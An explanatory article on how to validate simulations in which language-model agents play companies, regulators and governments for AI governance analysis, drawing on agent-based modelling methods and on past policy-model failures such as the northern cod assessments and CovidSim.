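# Validation standards for simulations with language-model agents in AI governance analysis

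## How these simulations work and what validating them means

An LLM-agent simulation is a computer simulation in which large language models choose what some or all of the actors do or say. AI governance is the study of how laws, institutions and company practices steer the development and use of AI. Researchers in this field build such simulations to examine situations that nobody can stage in reality, such as a race between AI companies or a nuclear crisis. Before a government enacts an AI regulation or an export control, analysts want to use simulations to forecast whether it will pass, whom it will affect and who stands to lose by it. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) addresses this need by introducing a dataset of dated policy decisions for testing such forecasts.

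Validation tests whether a simulation's output deserves any weight in a decision. It means checking that the simulation matches its target, the part of the real world it is meant to tell us about, well enough for a stated use. Researchers are publishing simulations faster than they are validating them. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* finds no agreement on how to validate such simulations. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises much of the literature for offering a few hand-picked transcripts as proof of realism and seldom measuring how much results vary from one run (one complete play, start to finish) to the next. Transcripts can establish face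 validity, the judgement that output looks plausible to a reader or an expert, but this is a poor test here because language models learn to produce plausible text.

### One turn, step by step

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue any text it receives. The text it receives, from a user or another program, is called the prompt. The same prompt can produce different replies unless the operator switches off the model's randomness. A persona is text that tells the model which actor to play and what that actor knows and wants, for example, "You are the strategy team of an AI company. Your market share fell last month." An agent is the model with its persona, some record of what has happened so far and a set of actions it may take. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such systems, distinguishes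 personas that a designer writes, personas that another model writes and personas that researchers derive from existing data.

A simulation by Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, shows how the parts fit together. It represents a market in which six AI companies compete for customers and for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, while a regulator and several kinds of investor look on. Each run lasts 40 rounds of one month. Two of the companies, Orion Labs and Apex AI, are enough to follow one round. (The names are fictional so that the language model cannot draw on a real company's reputation.)

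The program first assembles a prompt for each company. Orion's prompt contains its own private beliefs and strategy, along with public information such as last month's scores, market shares, incidents and penalties, but not Apex's plans. Neither company's prompt contains the hidden numbers that record how capable each product really is, because an agent that saw them would be acting on information no real company has.

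Orion's agent replies in text with a division of its budget between research, safety and product, such as 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Code has to read the reply, check it and turn it into numbers. In this simulation, the code also averages the new division with those of the two previous months, on the assumption that a company cannot change direction in four weeks.

Somebody or something must now decide what happens as a result. This is the adjudicator's job, and here the adjudicator is a set of formulas. A company's progress depends on an effective budget:

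effective budget = √*b* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *b* is the money available, *e* is an efficiency factor, normally 0.1, and *c* is the company's average capability on a scale from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the money therefore only doubles the progress, and progress slows as capability nears the ceiling. The program then scores both companies, publishes the table and draws incidents at random, at a base rate of 20 per cent per company per month. Simulated consumers switch supplier according to coded rules.

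The regulator moves after the incidents and the media coverage. Its agent can choose among seven measures that range from a voluntary commitment to a sanction. If it commissions an audit of Orion, the code multiplies Orion's efficiency by 0.85 for three months. Dave and colleagues chose the 0.85 themselves instead of having a language model determine how much an audit slows a company down. A reader who wants to know what the simulation implies about audits therefore has to examine that number as well as the agents' arguments.

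The audit takes effect at the start of the next round. The language model keeps nothing between calls, so the program must write the relevant history into each new prompt, and the designer decides what is relevant. In the nuclear crisis simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let old moves fade from the record but kept dramatic betrayals, however long ago they happened.

An adjudicator can be a language model instead of a set of formulas. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), six nation agents choose from 30 actions over 14 turns, and a "world model" turns each turn's moves into the summary that opens the next. When a language model is the adjudicator, its guesses about the effects of, say, a naval blockade become part of the result, and a critic cannot find those guesses by reading the code.

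### Coded rules and human players

A traditional agent-based model also produces collective outcomes from many separate actors behaving and interacting, but their behaviour follows coded rules. Dave and colleagues wrote a version of this kind for the companies in their simulation. After a critical incident, other things being equal, the coded Orion moves 12 percentage points of its budget from research to safety, then another 4.8 points the next month and 1.9 the month after. Anyone who doubts this rule can read it, change the 12 to a 6 and run the model again. The language-model Orion gives a written and often sensible justification for its budget, but there is no rule to inspect. Dave and colleagues ran the coded version 50 times per condition and the main language-model version 10 times. They base their claims about how often a result occurs on the coded runs, and use the language-model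 runs mostly to examine why actors do what they do.

In a wargame, people play the roles, often officials or specialists in the subject, and an umpire or a panel usually adjudicates. The players bring experience that nobody has written down, and they can propose moves the designer never thought of. They are expensive to assemble, so a wargame may be run once or twice, while a computer model runs hundreds of times. An LLM-agent simulation can be repeated like an agent-based model, and its agents can use language freely, like the players in a wargame. However, it lacks the readable rules of an agent-based model and the human players of a wargame.

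### What AI governance analysts simulate

One common subject is the development race, in which companies or countries choose between building AI quickly and building it safely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, puts recent language models into idealised races.

Some simulations study reactions to regulation. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a developer, a regulator and a user. The user chooses whether to trust the AI system, the developer whether to comply with the rules or cut corners, and the regulator whether to be strict or lenient. In one set of runs, a developer with a trusting user has a payoff of 3.5 for complying. The payoff for cutting corners is 2.5 under a strict regulator and 4 under a lenient one. Users were then allowed to base their trust on the regulator's reputation. In single-round games with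 the same payoffs, this promoted trust and safe development when OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the parts, but led to low trust when Mistral Large did. An analyst who had tried only one of the two models would not have seen that the result depended on the choice of model.

In Payne's simulation of international crises, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The program occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more escalatory one and disclosed the accident only to that side. The games produced about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, roughly three times the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. That volume is not evidence that leaders would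 reason this way, and Payne argues that such simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether firms would adopt AI faster if they could insure against its failures. Its simulated market runs for 300 days and has 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer for firms that the others will not cover. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, makes the firms' decisions and does the bargaining, while formulas set the insurers' prices. The losses are based on real mistakes that an AI agent made while carrying out 68,058 office tasks, such as file clean-up and email drafting. A fixed procedure converted these mistakes into money. The researchers ran three matched pairs of simulations, in which both runs had the same firms and underlying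 task failures and differed only in whether insurance was on sale. With insurance, 84.38 per cent of firms used AI at the end, against 74.97 per cent without it, and average bankruptcies fell from 4.33 firms to 1.33. The gap in adoption was 5.9 percentage points in one pair and 13.4 in another, which is a wide spread for three pairs.

The comparison with reality covers only patterns. Adoption in the simulation follows an S-curve, as it often does for new technologies. Digital industries adopt earlier, and large firms tend to adopt before medium ones, and medium ones before small ones. Both patterns are in line with Eurostat's figures, though the size order held in only 61 per cent of the later rounds. UK cyber-insurance statistics served as a similar guide to who buys cover. These checks are reasonable, but matching an S-curve is weak evidence, since many models in which firms copy their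 neighbours produce one. The comparison does not test the 9.41-point effect of insurance, which is the finding a policymaker would care about. The nearest outside evidence cited for that effect is a field experiment on rainfall insurance for farmers in Ghana.

The rules for turning a reply into an action also affect the result. The model must fill in a form with a yes or no, a score between 0 and 1, a reason, a vendor and a contract length. The code accepts a "yes" only if the score clears a threshold, which the prompt states. The threshold is slightly lower when insurance is on sale. When it is not, the code also counts the neighbours' use of AI at only four-fifths of its actual level, which makes adoption harder still. Some of the adoption gap therefore comes from rules that the designers wrote, and none of their published variations removes those rules to measure how much.

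Yuan and colleagues reran the insured market with coded rules in place of the language model. Adoption was 75.84 per cent, the share of firms with insurance was 41 per cent instead of 82, and bankruptcies were 4.67. Insured firms under coded rules went bankrupt about as often as uninsured firms under the language model. The two versions cannot both describe how real firms behave, and only evidence about real firms could show which is closer. The researchers call the insurance layer a "controlled proof of concept" and point out that their insured firms never grow careless, though real ones might.

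### Verification, validation, accreditation and credibility

Military modellers have had to define these terms because their simulations inform decisions about weapons and training. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), a department-wide instruction, defines verification as determining that a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation is determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, which an organisation issues through its own procedures.

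Research papers often blur verification and validation. Yuan and colleagues, under the heading of experimental validation, report that firms saw exactly three vendors in every adoption decision. The code never shows a firm more than three. The check is useful verification that the program works as designed, but it doesn't compare the simulated firms with real ones.

An invented example shows how much verification and validation can differ. A ministry is considering whether to double the fine for AI companies that have a serious incident. A contractor builds a simulation to this specification: company agents report every incident, the regulator's staff process each report and issue a fine, and the companies then set next month's safety budget. Testers check the logs of 1,000 runs and find that every incident produced a report, every report led to a fine of the right amount, and the accounts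 balance. The simulation therefore passes verification. In these runs, doubling the fine cuts reported incidents by 30 per cent.

The ministry then looks at a neighbouring industry where fines doubled some years ago. Reports fell by about 30 per cent there too, but hospital records show as many injuries as before. The companies had stopped reporting some of them, which the simulated companies could not do because their personas required them to report everything. The simulation therefore fails validation for the ministry's question, even though its fall in reports matched the real one.

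Credibility is different again, since it concerns what people believe. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a study of agent-based models in policymaking, defines it as a measure of confidence in what a model allows its users to infer about the target. Officials may ignore a valid model because it has too little documentation, which modellers call the model builder's risk. They may also act on an invalid model, which is called the model user's risk and is more dangerous. Language models probably make this second error easier to make, since every simulated minister can give an articulate reason for a bad prediction.

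### Why validity depends on the use

The ministry might still be able to use its simulation to estimate how many staff the regulator needs to process 50 reports a month. The answer depends on how long a report takes to handle, and the companies' honesty hardly matters. If the simulated handling times agree with the regulator's own records, the same code may be valid for planning staff numbers while remaining invalid for setting fines. A decision-maker therefore learns very little from hearing that a simulation is "validated" unless the use is also named. The Department of Defense asks for a detailed statement of the intended use, covering the class of problem, how the user will apply the simulation, and the kind of output.

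A simulation needs less evidence behind it if it is used only to generate hypotheses. Dave and colleagues present theirs this way and say that it predicts no real market. They rate each assumption behind their main result as calibrated (fitted to outside data), anchored (supported in outline by data or literature) or stipulated (chosen by them). They rate only one, the delay before scores on private tests appear, as calibrated outright. The weights that determine what each benchmark measures are stipulated, and every score in the simulation depends on them. In their language-model runs, keeping test questions secret narrowed the gap between a company's scores and its customers' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. This result justifies looking for the same effect on real leaderboards, but not telling a regulator that secrecy will widen the gap on three benchmarks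 in 13.

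## Validation methods from agent-based modelling

Simulation modellers debated validation for decades before language-model agents existed, and most of their methods also apply to simulations with these agents. The evidence that validation requires depends on the model's purpose, and four purposes cover most of the simulations that AI governance analysts build.

| Purpose | What the modeller claims | What the modeller has to show |
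|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model anticipates a well-defined feature of data that nobody has seen yet, accurately enough to be useful | Successful forecasts in several cases whose outcomes the modeller did not know, and the conditions under which the model works |
| Explanation | The mechanisms in the model could have produced a known outcome | Mechanisms that fit what we know of the target, a match with the outcome, and a search for conditions that break the match |
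| Exploration | A set of assumptions has certain general consequences | Thorough checks of the code and runs across a wide range of settings, with no claim about the real world |
| Illustration | An idea is possible, or easier to grasp through an example | One clear example, labelled as an example |

As with the ministry's simulation of fines, evidence that supports a model for one use does not support it for another. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and James Kramer simulated how Bali's temples coordinate water use among farmers. Their model supports an explanation of an arrangement Lansing had observed in the field, but it gives no reason to predict that similar temples will appear wherever farmers share a river. In the Cévennes National Park in France, farmers took part in role-playing sessions, supported by an agent-based model, about pine trees spreading into their pastures. Afterwards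 they asked to use the same model to plan their land management. The modellers had never intended it for planning, so they designed a new version with finer spatial detail.

### Inputs, processes and outputs

A simulation can produce the right output from wrong inputs or wrong processes if the errors cancel, so modellers check the parts separately. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) trace one of the earliest procedures to Naylor and Finger in 1967. The modeller states the model's assumptions, tests them against evidence where possible, then compares the model's input-output relationships with those of the real system.

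For the ministry that wanted to double its fines, the inputs include the number of companies and the current fines, which it can look up. The processes include what a company does after a fine, and the outputs are incident reports and injuries. The ministry could have caught its mistake by checking the processes before running the simulation, for which it only had to ask a few compliance officers what happens to incident reports when each one brings twice the fine.

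*The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) suggests testing each major component alone, under all the conditions it could meet in the full simulation. This is feasible for a simulated company that follows coded rules, but a company played by a language model reads free text from other agents, so a tester can only sample the conditions. Even if every component passes its tests, the full simulation can still be wrong. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) reports that papers often use evidence about individual agents to support claims about the behaviour of a whole simulated society.

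Some of this checking can be automated. Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series*, built a system in which a language model reads a simulation's description, plots the simulation's output and scores how well the two agree. On 50 snapshots of simulated flocks, the model's judgements were close to those of human labellers. But the score measures agreement with the behaviour expected from the description, so a high score mainly shows that the simulation behaves as its designers intended.

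### Calibration and held-out data

Suppose a modeller has yearly figures for the share of firms using AI from 2020 to 2025. She calibrates her simulation by adjusting how strongly firms imitate each other until it matches the figures for 2020 to 2023, then runs it forward without further changes. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are her held-out data. If the simulation predicts them better than a simple rule such as "same growth as last year", it has passed a real test. Larooij and Törnberg describe an LLM-agent simulation of online shopping that used this method. Its builders gave the agents part of the purchase history in an Amazon dataset and compared the agents' later choices with the rest.

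The held-out test works only once. If the simulation misses 2024 and the modeller adjusts it and tries again, she is fitting it to the held-out years too, even if her paper still describes them as held out. With enough adjustable parts she will get a match, and a 500-word persona offers many things to adjust. According to Larooij and Törnberg, calibration in nearly all the LLM-agent studies they reviewed amounts to rewriting prompts, generally to make the output look more plausible.

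If the agents are language models, their training data may include the held-out years, which would contaminate the test. Even without contamination, passing the test supports the simulation only for conditions like those in the historical record. A licensing regime that no country has tried could change how firms imitate one another, and the imitation parameter fitted to data from 2020 to 2025 may then be wrong.

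### Right outcome, wrong cause

In a hypothetical example, ten AI companies begin publishing safety reports over six months, and the running total is 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 10.

Imitation could produce these totals. One company publishes unprompted, and each of the others waits until a certain number of companies have published. One waits for one company, two wait for two, three wait for four, two wait for seven, and the last waits for nine. If each company publishes a month after its condition is met, a simulation with these rules reproduces the totals exactly.

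Falling costs could also produce these totals. In this version, the companies ignore one another, and preparing a report gets cheaper every month. Each company publishes when the cost drops below what a report is worth to it. If those worths are set suitably for the ten companies, the totals are again 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 10.

Suppose a lawsuit deters the company that would have published first. In the imitation model, no company ever publishes, because each remaining one is waiting for another to go first, while in the cost model the other nine still publish on schedule. A government deciding whether to protect the first company from lawsuits needs to know which model is right, and it cannot learn this from the perfect fit to six months of data.

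Zhao and colleagues call a model "phenomenal" if it reproduces a pattern without representing what causes it. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Carl Craver, is a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers even though most people don't multiply that way. Their four-level scale rates how plausible a simulation's mechanism is separately from how well the simulation reproduces its target. To get beyond the phenomenal level, a modeller has to state which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real mechanism. This is hard with a language model, because nobody can yet tell whether an agent's choice drew on relevant knowledge of human behaviour or on something unrelated.

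They conclude that phenomenal models cannot be used to test interventions. That is too strict if a model has a record of forecasting the effects of similar interventions, and they accept that checking predictions against observed outcomes may be enough where such outcomes exist. AI governance rarely has such outcomes, so an analyst assessing an untried rule has to rely mostly on a plausible mechanism.

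Pattern-oriented modelling rules out possible mechanisms. The modeller collects several patterns from the real system, usually three to five and preferably at different scales. She then builds each candidate mechanism into the full model in turn and keeps only those that reproduce every pattern. In the example, she could look for a month when somebody released a free reporting template. The cost model implies a jump in publications, whereas the imitation model implies no jump. She could also check whether companies held back from publishing when an early publisher withdrew its report.

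Testing a model against several patterns makes a wrong mechanism less likely to pass. If a wrong mechanism has a one-in-five chance of matching any one pattern, its chance of matching four independent patterns is 1 in 625. Rising adoption and rising spending on adoption are not independent, because they are nearly the same fact. The patterns also have to bear on the question, which the adoption patterns in Yuan and colleagues' insurance market did not. Even then, the right mechanism and two wrong ones may all match the patterns.

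Modellers have been slow to adopt pattern-oriented modelling, even in ecology, where it originated. *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* reports that explicit use of the method has not grown, although the number of agent-based models has risen rapidly. It attributes the slow uptake to the difficulty of identifying patterns and a lack of specific guidance.

The guidance that *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* finds missing would need an extra rule for language models against relying on well-known patterns as tests. The model's training data probably includes descriptions of these patterns, so the model may simply be repeating them.

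### Sensitivity analysis

Simulations contain numbers that somebody had to guess, such as the 0.85 by which an audit slows a company in Dave and colleagues' simulated market. Sensitivity analysis shows how much the results depend on these guesses. *Sensitivity analysis* (2016), a methods paper on agent-based models, separates four questions: whether a result is robust, which elements influence it most, how they interact, and in which direction the result moves when an element changes.

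The standard measure of influence is the first-order index:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the outcome and X_i is one uncertain input. Averaging Y over all the other inputs gives one mean for each value of X_i, and the numerator is the variance of those means. The index is the share of Y's total variance that X_i accounts for on its own.

Take a simulation with two uncertain inputs, the frequency of audits and the size of fines. Each has two equally likely values. The cells give the average number of incidents a year:

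| | Low fines | High fines |
|---|---|---|
| Rare audits | 20 | 20 |
| Frequent audits | 16 | 8 |

The overall mean is 16, and the variance is (16 + 16 + 0 + 64) / 4 = 24. Incidents average 20 with rare audits and 12 with frequent ones. Both averages are 4 away from the mean, so their variance is 16 and the index for audits is 16/24, or 0.67. For fines, the averages are 18 and 14, the variance is 4, and the index is 0.17. The remaining 0.17 comes from their interaction, since high fines reduce incidents only when audits are frequent. The total-order index adds an input's interactions to its own effect, giving 0.83 for audits and 0.33 for fines.

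An analyst who started with rare audits and low fines and changed one input at a time would have concluded that fines make no difference. In *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, Ligtenberg, ten Broeke and van Voorn (2016) compare an extended version of this one-at-a-time approach with two methods that divide the variance in a model's output among its inputs. They warn that the nonlinear interactions and emergent behaviour of agent-based models limit what any of the classical methods can reveal.

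The index for audits would still be 0.67 if audits caused incidents instead of preventing them, because variance has no direction. The index also depends on the range of values the analyst tries and on random variation between runs. If runs with identical settings scatter around these averages with a variance of 24, the total variance doubles and the index for audits halves to 0.33. Most importantly, the index measures influence only inside the model, so audits could dominate the simulation and barely matter in the real industry.

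Testing many input values is expensive with language models. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a modest simulation in which 100 agents each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two inputs, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1 (their review gives $500,000, but its own figures work out to $100,000). Prices change quickly, but each added input still multiplies the number of runs.

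### Documentation, replication and second models

Replication tests whether a result follows from the model as its authors describe it. Larooij and Törnberg recall that researchers who tried to rebuild published agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some findings turned out to result from software bugs.

The ODD protocol (short for Overview, Design concepts, Details) is the field's main remedy. It is a standard format for describing a model fully enough for a stranger to rebuild it, and it has seven elements:

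1. the model's purpose and the patterns that will serve to evaluate it
2. its entities, their variables, and the scales of time and space
3. the processes and the order in which they happen
4. the design concepts, including which behaviour the modeller imposes and which emerges from agents' decisions
5. the starting conditions
6. the input data
7. the submodels in full detail

Grimm and colleagues admit that many ODD descriptions are still too sloppy for others to rebuild the model, because modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Outside the life sciences, the share of papers using the ODD protocol has hardly grown.

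A faithful ODD description of Yuan and colleagues' insurance market would have to list the lower adoption threshold for firms that can buy insurance, where readers could see it. But readers still couldn't rebuild the simulation from the description, because one of its submodels is a particular language model that no text can specify. Researchers who build simulations with LLM agents therefore need to record the exact model version, every prompt, the randomness settings, the memory rules and the code that parses replies. If the provider later withdraws that model version, exact replication becomes impossible.

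Modellers can also compare a simulation with a second model of the same target. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this with two classic models of how opinions spread. In the DeGroot model, each person adopts the average opinion of their neighbours. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each person averages only the neighbouring opinions within a set distance of their own. Someone at 0.5 with neighbours at 0.6, 0.4 and −0.7 moves to 0.1 under DeGroot's rule. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with a distance of 0.3, they ignore the −0.7 and stay at 0.5. DeGroot's rule tends towards consensus, while the Hegselmann–Krause rule can leave a population polarised.

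The researchers had 20 language-model agents discuss free markets and planned economies. A program turned each agent's numerical opinion into a phrase such as "slightly in favor of", which the agent expressed in a post. Each agent then read the posts of neighbours within the set distance and updated its view, which the language model converted back into a number. At every step the researchers fed in the reference model's current opinions, so errors could not build up. With carefully chosen prompts, the agents ended up on the wrong side of the question in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in the main test, far better than agents that answered at random. In one setting, however, a trivial rewording raised the error rate from 11.8 to 44 per cent.

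Some of the error came from turning numbers into words, not from how agents influence one another. Opinions changed noticeably when the language model did this without a fixed list of phrases. The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now obsolete, but the design works for any model.

Agreement with a reference model shows that agents carry out a rule the researcher understands, but not that people follow that rule. Ju and colleagues point out that the classic opinion models themselves often fail to match real dynamics. Even perfect agreement may add little, since the classic model is free to run and anyone can read it. The comparison is most useful as a preliminary test, because if an agent cannot follow a simple, known rule, researchers have no grounds to trust it with a complicated, unknown one.

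### What researchers check in practice

Larooij and Törnberg searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, on 27 March 2025 to find out how many LLM-agent studies use methods like these. They added papers from the reference lists of relevant studies to the 209 search results, then screened everything, first by title and abstract and then in full. They kept the 35 studies that used language models to generate the behaviour of several interacting agents and explicitly aimed to simulate human social behaviour.

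Fifteen of the 35 studies reviewed relied solely on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their main method. Typically, researchers or paid raters judged whether the output looked believable. In some studies a language model did the judging, which is circular. About half of the 35 included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the reviewers consider an improvement on older agent-based work. Most studies reported a single run.

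The reviewers also found that the checks often did not suit the study's purpose. If a simulation is supposed to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users, realistic-sounding posts are little evidence that it works. A more relevant test would be to compare the agents with real users in how they share posts, respond to what they see and form connections. Objective tests tended to reveal differences that human raters had missed, such as agents being wordier and more polite than people.

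One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might disagree with some of the judgements about suitability. Many of the 35 were preprints, and the figures describe the field in early 2025.

They attribute the weak record to the nature of language models as well as to careless research. Nobody can trace why a language model gives a particular reply, and replies vary from run to run. Models also misrepresent social groups, often by exaggerating stereotypes, and they may reproduce published findings, which look like new discoveries. They can also behave erratically in situations unlike anything in their training data. This last problem is especially serious for AI governance, where the situations of most interest have never happened.

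### Idealised models and policy

A defender of these simulations might reply that such standards are too demanding, because science depends on idealised models that match no particular case. The usual example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which simulated residents move if fewer than about 30 per cent of their neighbours are like them. Even this mild preference produces sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model predicts nothing about any real city, but it shows that sharp segregation can arise without strong prejudice.

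This defence works well for Schelling's model, whose few rules anyone can check, but less well for LLM-agent simulations. Larooij and Törnberg argue that a language model's opacity removes the clarity that makes idealised models valuable, and that without empirical validation such simulations appear to contribute neither theory nor findings. They would still use these simulations for early theorising and for trying out ideas quickly.

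Suppose a minister believes that AI companies race only when reckless people run them. A coded model in which cautious companies race anyway would refute this, and the minister should stop using the argument. The refutation is weaker if the companies are language-model agents. Agents given a cautious persona may have raced because their training data is full of stories about AI races, and nobody can inspect the rule they followed.

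The minister could not use either version to decide how large a fine to set, because idealised models are not built to estimate magnitudes. They can also mislead through what they leave out. Larooij and Törnberg note the criticism that Schelling's model makes segregation look like a natural result of individual preferences and ignores causes that governments can act on, such as structural racism and discriminatory lending.

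Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, see the clearest value of language-model agents in serious games and interactive simulations, and have more doubts about using them for explanation and prediction. They also warn that in exploratory work, agents may avoid the aggressive behaviour that a real crisis would involve, because developers train models to be helpful and harmless. An analyst who runs 100 simulated crises and sees no disaster therefore cannot conclude that a real disaster is unlikely.

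Using a simulation for exploration is easier to justify when someone can check its findings without relying on the simulation. Suppose a company agent avoids a draft rule on large AI models by splitting its product into two smaller ones. A lawyer can read the draft and confirm that the loophole exists, even if the agent was unrealistic. But to estimate how many companies would use the loophole, the ministry would need a simulation that had passed the tests for prediction.

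## Past policy simulations that failed and the checks they lacked

Governments have acted on simulations that had not passed tests of this kind, sometimes with serious consequences. A simulation can mislead them in three ways. The model may represent its target inaccurately. Officials may use a sound model for a purpose it was neither built nor tested for. Or someone may omit the uncertainty when reporting the result to decision-makers, so that "between 5,000 and 50,000 deaths" becomes "9,000 deaths". These faults need different checks, since testing the code, for example, does not prevent someone from leaving the error range out of a briefing.

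The Canadian cod assessments of the 1980s and Britain's best-known pandemic simulation of 2020 are both well documented, and together they illustrate all three faults.

### The northern cod assessments

On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, stopped all cod fishing off the northeast coast of Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, present the fishery's collapse as a warning to agent-based modellers. The model involved was a set of equations for estimating the cod population, not an agent-based model, and it did not represent fishermen.

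The government set a cod quota based on its scientists' assessment of the stock. After 1977, its policy was to let boats take roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year. If there were only half as many cod as the scientists thought, boats that filled their quota would take two-fifths.

The scientists started from catch records. A cod caught at age eight in 1985 must have been alive at age four in 1981, so past catches, with an allowance for natural deaths, give a fair picture of past stocks. They cannot reveal how many fish are still in the sea. For that the scientists needed an outside indicator, and they had two: surveys by research vessels and the catch rates of commercial boats. Using catch rates means relying on a simple relation:

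catch rate = *q* × *N*

Here *N* is the size of the stock and *q*, the catchability, is the share of it that a standard amount of fishing brings in. If *q* stays constant, catch rates rise and fall with the stock. But the fleet was getting better at finding and catching cod, so *q* was rising. Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. If *q* rose by half (an invented figure) over those years, the stock only doubled.

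Baird, Bishop and Murphy (1991), in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, describe the error frankly from inside the fisheries department. The surveys always implied a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The assessors usually chose the midpoint because they saw no reason to give either figure more weight. Averaging works when errors fall on both sides of the truth, but these did not. Suppose the survey figure of 600,000 tonnes is correct, while the catch rates imply 1.2 million. The midpoint is then 50 per cent too high, and the same method will overestimate the stock again next year.

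The assessors of the northern cod stock had three criteria for deciding which version of their model fitted best, and in virtually every case the three favoured different versions. The choice was partly subjective, and the criteria sometimes changed from one year to the next. The 1986 survey was unusually high. The two surveys before it had been low, but the assessors doubted them because the water had been exceptionally cold in those years, and they let the high survey influence the result. Their 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990, newer data had cut the estimate for 1986 to about 60 per cent of what the 1987 assessment had given. Harris (1990), in the official inquiry, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, concluded that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the intended rate.

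The model was wrong, and comparing its original estimates with later ones would probably have exposed this. Each new assessment re-estimates earlier years with more data, so the scientists could have checked whether their original figures were consistently too high. Reporting the survey and catch-rate estimates side by side, instead of their midpoint, would have shown the government that the two disagreed in the same direction every time. Harris also wanted outside scientists to review the assessments. Inshore fishermen had been openly sceptical for years, and Harris thought their doubts might have served as a warning had the department been less committed to believing its strategy was working.

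Researchers disagree about how far the model caused the collapse. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, treat the use of commercial catch rates as a major risk for overestimating any stock. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, re-estimated the stock from survey data alone. He agrees that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans later listed mismanagement as one of several hypotheses, and noted that offshore survey numbers fell steeply after 1992 even though the fishery was closed.

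The government also had a corrected estimate three years before the closure. The revised assessment in early 1989 implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes under the existing policy. The quota for that year was 235,000 tonnes, which by the new estimate would keep the stock stable but left no margin if that estimate was still too high. Even the people correcting the error remained too hopeful. Harris saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival in February 1990, and U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a summary written after the correction, predicted further growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes. Better validation might have produced the lower estimate sooner, but it could not have forced anyone to act on it.

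### CovidSim and the reuse of an influenza model

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which gave the results of a simulation now called CovidSim. The simulation represented each person in Great Britain individually, used census data to help place them in households, schools and workplaces, and modelled infection passing between them. CovidSim is therefore agent-based in the broad sense, but its simulated people make no decisions. The modellers set the compliance rate for each measure by hand, for example 70 per cent of households for isolating the sick and 50 per cent for quarantining whole families.

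The team predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, a situation they called unlikely. They found that milder measures might halve the deaths but would still overwhelm hospitals. The remaining option was suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink. According to *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021), the simulation played an important part in moving the British government to suppression.

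CovidSim was a modified version of a simulation for planning against pandemic influenza. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) argues that such reuse needs its own justification, including evidence that the old parameter values still hold. The Imperial team replaced many of them, taking the death rate from Chinese cases and the speed of spread from Wuhan. But it assumed contacts in schools were double those elsewhere because this reproduced how often children had caught influenza in past pandemics, although nobody yet knew whether children would spread the new virus in the same way.

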